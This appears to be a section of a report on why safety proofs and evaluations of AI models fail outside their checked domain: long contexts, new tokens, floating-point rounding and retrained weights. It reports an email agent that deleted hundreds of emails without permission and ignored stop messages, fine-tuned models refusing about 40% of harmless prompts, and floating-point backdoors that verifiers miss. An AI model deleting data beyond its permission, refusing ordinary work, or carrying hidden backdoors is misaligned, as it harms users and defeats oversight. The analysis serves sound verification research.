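A language model's input normally includes the earlier messages in a conversation, so a check of its replies to first messages doesn't cover the longer input it receives by the twentieth. None of the models in the studies below had been proven safe, but the studies show how much behaviour can change as inputs grow.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave AI agents 44 harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text after each one. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without the extra text and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the text grew. Its final rate was half the original according to the paper's results section, but about 10% according to the abstract. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

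These changes are hard to extrapolate. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of extra text than with 200,000. Grok 4 Fast's lower refusal rate didn't make it more dangerous in this test, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks.

Much shorter conversations can change a model's behaviour if the user keeps asking. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 conversations with simulated users who said they intended to treat themselves. The first answer was safe in 73% of the conversations, but only 28% contained no unsafe answer. More than half of the conversations that began safely had an unsafe second answer. Follow-ups that made comparisons with what other people do led to unsafe answers in 80% of these conversations, while questions about getting the drugs did so in 22%.

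*BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often tool-using agents carried out a harmful request after first refusing it. This happened after at most 10% of refusals by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but after 47% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% of those by Mistral Large 3. A high initial refusal rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing whole conversations.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) explored every branch of short conversation trees and sampled longer conversations with three open-weight models. Nearly all first answers were safe, but the share of safe answers fell as low as 15% later on. The cause may be pressure from the user rather than length itself, but in either case a guarantee for first messages doesn't cover later ones.

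Models also become worse at following harmless instructions as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations with rules such as "answer in at most 100 words". The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| Rules | Average fall across all models | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
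| One rule from the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three rules, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

Part of the decline may come from the test software. When a conversation became too long for a model, the software kept only the most recent text, so the model may no longer have received the original rule.

The number of rules is another bound that people can easily exceed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules at once. With 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any of its 160 essays. The models may still have followed most of the rules. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in 1.7% of its essays.

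OpenAI has reported similar problems in its own systems. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), it acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge over time. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's existing evaluations missed failures in a model built to work alone for long periods, and its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and restored it after further training, new safeguards and new tests.

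Sometimes an agent loses the instruction altogether. Willison (2026) quotes a post by Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, about an email agent called OpenClaw. Yue had told it to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for permission. This worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was so large that the software compacted the agent's context, replacing older text with a shorter version, and the instruction was lost. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and ignored messages telling it to stop.

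Even an exhaustive check of the language model over its whole context window could have missed this fault, because the fault was in the software that chose the model's input. A filter outside the model that blocks deletions until the user approves them would have kept working at any length.

A proof for every input of up to n tokens still covers a longer conversation until the full text passes n tokens. Beyond that point, we need either new evidence or one of the theorems on longer inputs from the last section, and all of that theorem's assumptions must hold.

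### New tokens, languages and images

Changing a model's vocabulary can break a guarantee on old inputs as well as new ones. If we add a symbol c to the toy model, the proof doesn't cover the 25 new inputs of up to three symbols that contain c. On the 14 old inputs, a still scores higher than b if their scores haven't changed, but c can score higher than both, so the model may no longer always output a.

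A specialised network can fail on an unfamiliar symbol without warning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that their gene-finding network is exact for DNA strings of every length that contain only the letters A, C, G and T. The network treats any other letter as lying outside a gene. This restriction matters in practice because DNA files often contain the letter N where the sequencing machine couldn't identify a base.

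An input in a new language can still be inside the domain of a check. A check of every string of up to n tokens covers Welsh as well as English, as long as the model uses the same tokens for both. A check of a list of English prompts covers no Welsh, and it may not cover other short English inputs either, as Somani's three-symbol counterexample outside the 1,280-prompt domain illustrates.

Many models turn images into vectors that don't match any token, so a proof about every string of tokens doesn't apply to an input with an image, however small the image is. The proof still covers text-only inputs if adding the image component left the rest of the model unchanged.

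### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most neural network verifiers assume exact real numbers, but the deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the 32-bit format can't store 2²⁴ + 1.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used such rounding errors to find false results from two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) then built networks designed to behave differently on different machines. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. If the sum is wrong, a backdoor hidden in the network changes its answers. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic.

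Another version depends on the order of additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, its extra neuron would add 512 copies of 1/256, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In that order, the result is 2. If 2²⁴ comes first, rounding removes every copy of 1/256 and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor.

Szász and colleagues ran this version in eight environments, and it was 98.11% accurate in seven of them. In the eighth, where the Flux library ran it on a graphics processor one image at a time, it was 0.11% accurate. Processing ten images at a time on the same hardware restored the accuracy to 98.11%. An engineer could therefore activate the backdoor just by changing how many images the system processes together.

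All ten verifier configurations tested on these networks missed the backdoor that depends on precision, and six missed the one that depends on order. All ten also missed a harder order-based backdoor, although none of the eight environments activated it.

These networks are attacks, so we can't infer from them how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both kinds. A certificate here is a guarantee that no image within a certain distance of a test image gets a different label. In three ordinary 32-bit networks, a search found no false certificates at the usual distances, but it found some at much smaller distances of about two millionths or less.

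Murray then added a large constant (one million for the digit network) to every value in each network's last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it made the digit network's rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

| Images | False certificates found, ordinary network | False certificates found, altered network | Ordinary network: images certified in exact arithmetic | Ordinary network: images certified after allowing for rounding |
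|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 24 | 95.74% | 95.50% |
| Clothing | 0 | 204 | 83.65% | 82.16% |
| Small colour photographs | 0 | 370 | 46.12% | 18.90% |

The last column comes from Murray's own certifier, which calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs and increases the lead required for the right label to match. It rejected every false certificate in the table. It also lost more than half of the certificates for the colour photographs, but using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raised the certified share to 32.95%.

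When the certifier allowed for rounding, it certified as many images as before in 64-bit arithmetic but none in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious obstacle to certifying large language models, which commonly use 16 bits or fewer per number.

Another response is to verify the deployed code itself. Manino and colleagues show why this matters with SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which always increases with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, its output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing is therefore invalid for the program.

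A known violation in a network can also fail to appear in the code that implements it. When Manino and colleagues translated networks from a verification competition into C, they dropped two of the 208 problems with known violations because they couldn't reproduce those violations in the code.

Software verifiers still do badly on such code. On the 912 problems that Manino and colleagues set, CBMC got 371 right and 121 wrong. ESBMC got none wrong but settled only 162, with 15 minutes of processor time per problem. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems about small networks with at most 24 units per layer.

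Fixing the order of operations helps too. Szász and colleagues prove that a standard way of bounding a sum is sound if it follows exactly the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed program. Without a fixed order, the verifier has to find the order that gives the worst result, which they suspect is NP-hard. A fixed order usually makes the program slower, because graphics processors get part of their speed from adding many numbers in parallel.

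Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing weights for which 32-bit additions need no rounding. That guarantee is also bounded, since their network for computing distances in a maze is exact for up to 1.39 million steps in 32-bit arithmetic but gives wrong answers from step 684 in 16-bit arithmetic.

A proof about a network that computes in exact arithmetic still holds for that network when the program running it rounds its numbers. The proof also covers the program if the correct answer's score leads the others by more than the largest possible rounding error.

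### Sampling settings and new weights

In the toy model, the claim that b's probability never exceeds 0.4 holds at temperature 1 but fails at temperature 2. The higher temperature halves the difference between the scores, which raises b's probability after bbb from 0.38 to 0.44. The claim that a is more probable than b still holds, because changing the temperature doesn't change which score is higher.

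Changing a model's weights can alter its behavior far more than changing its temperature. A certificate for one checkpoint, or saved set of weights, stays true for that checkpoint but doesn't carry over to a fine-tuned version. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a reasoning model with two versions fine-tuned to be safer. The original refused 1.6% of the harmless test prompts, while the fine-tuned versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. The fine-tuned versions also refused more of the harmful requests. Training that improves one safety property can therefore make another claim false, such as the claim that the model answers ordinary questions about safe topics.

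Updates from developers can also make a model refuse more or less often. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases of models that accept images. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused slightly more often.

A certificate can be lost even if the property still holds. Somani verified a model with about 8,000 parameters, then trained another with the same intended design. The verifier couldn't prove that the new model's choices were robust to small internal changes, because on half of the inputs such a change might cross a boundary between two linear pieces of the network. No actual violation turned up. When Somani trained a version without the normalisation steps that created these boundaries, the verifier could prove robustness again.

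A certificate can still hold after the weights change if the resulting change in scores is provably small enough. In the toy model, the score for `a` is always at least 0.5 above any other, so `a` still has the highest score if fine-tuning moves each score by less than 0.25 on every input. For a large model, proving such a limit for every input may be as hard as the original check.

### Enforcing the bounds

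The most direct defence is to reject inputs outside the domain. If the guarantee covers inputs of up to n tokens, a program can count the tokens before each run and not run the model if there are more than n. The program must count everything the model receives, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and text from tools.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list similar guards for their networks:

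| Network | Bound | What happens outside it | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | Real dates from 1600 to 2399 | Gives some weekday anyway | Check the date |
| Gene finder | Only A, C, G and T | Treats other letters as outside a gene | Check the letters |
| Sudoku checker | Every cell filled | Calls unfinished grids invalid | Count the filled cells |
| Shortest path | Distances up to 4,096 | Reports 4,096 | Flag every answer of 4,096 |

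These guards take almost no computation. Their main drawback is that they make the system reject inputs it might have handled correctly. The shortest-path guard, for example, also flags routes whose true length is 4,096. A chatbot with a strict length limit would have to end long conversations and refuse long documents.

Shortening the input is more convenient than rejecting it, but it can remove an important instruction, as happened with Yue's inbox. The guarantee then covers only the shortened text, and the answer may be wrong for the original. Jia and Rinard's rounding step for aircraft controllers has a similar drawback, because it replaces the real measurements with nearby ones.

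Repeating the rules during a conversation might help even without a strict limit. When Canaverde and colleagues replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, but then often fell faster than before. Even if repeating the rules improves average behaviour, it doesn't restore a proof.

Some bounds cannot be enforced one input at a time. If a statistical guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, no filter can confirm this from a single prompt. A system can compare many prompts with the test set, but only after it has answered some of them.

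### Checking again after every change

A developer can also repeat the check whenever the weights, sampling settings, software or hardware change. Repeating Somani's check takes about a minute, and repeating the one by Wadhwa and colleagues takes about two minutes per prompt. Murray's certifier takes between a few seconds and a few minutes to prepare for each new network, then a few milliseconds per input.

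Proofs that depend on understanding the weights can take much more work to redo after retraining, because someone may have to find a new explanation. The old method may also be unable to certify the new model, as Somani found. The developer then has to choose between delaying the release, changing the model and releasing it without the guarantee.

Updating the verifier can also change the result. On Manino and colleagues' benchmark, the 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct verdicts and ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong. A developer who repeats a check should therefore record the versions of both the verifier and the model.

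### Publishing the domain with the claim

Users can stay within a guarantee's bounds only if they know what those bounds are. The claim "This circuit closes quotation marks correctly" is misleading without the list of prompts and the rule that the circuit chooses between only two marks. Somani fixed the list with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a prompt. A hash of the weights can likewise show whether a deployed model is the one the developer checked.

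Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish certified risk rates in a model's documentation, along with the test for bad answers and the collection of prompts. People who download the model could then repeat the calculation for the prompts they expect to receive. Customers who see only the text the model produces can't do this, so they would still have to trust the developer.

Publishing a guarantee's domain takes little work, but it can make the claim look much less impressive, and it shows attackers where the guarantee ends. If the domain is a list of prompts, other developers may train on it. An exhaustive check of the list would still be valid for their models, but good results would be weaker evidence about prompts outside it.
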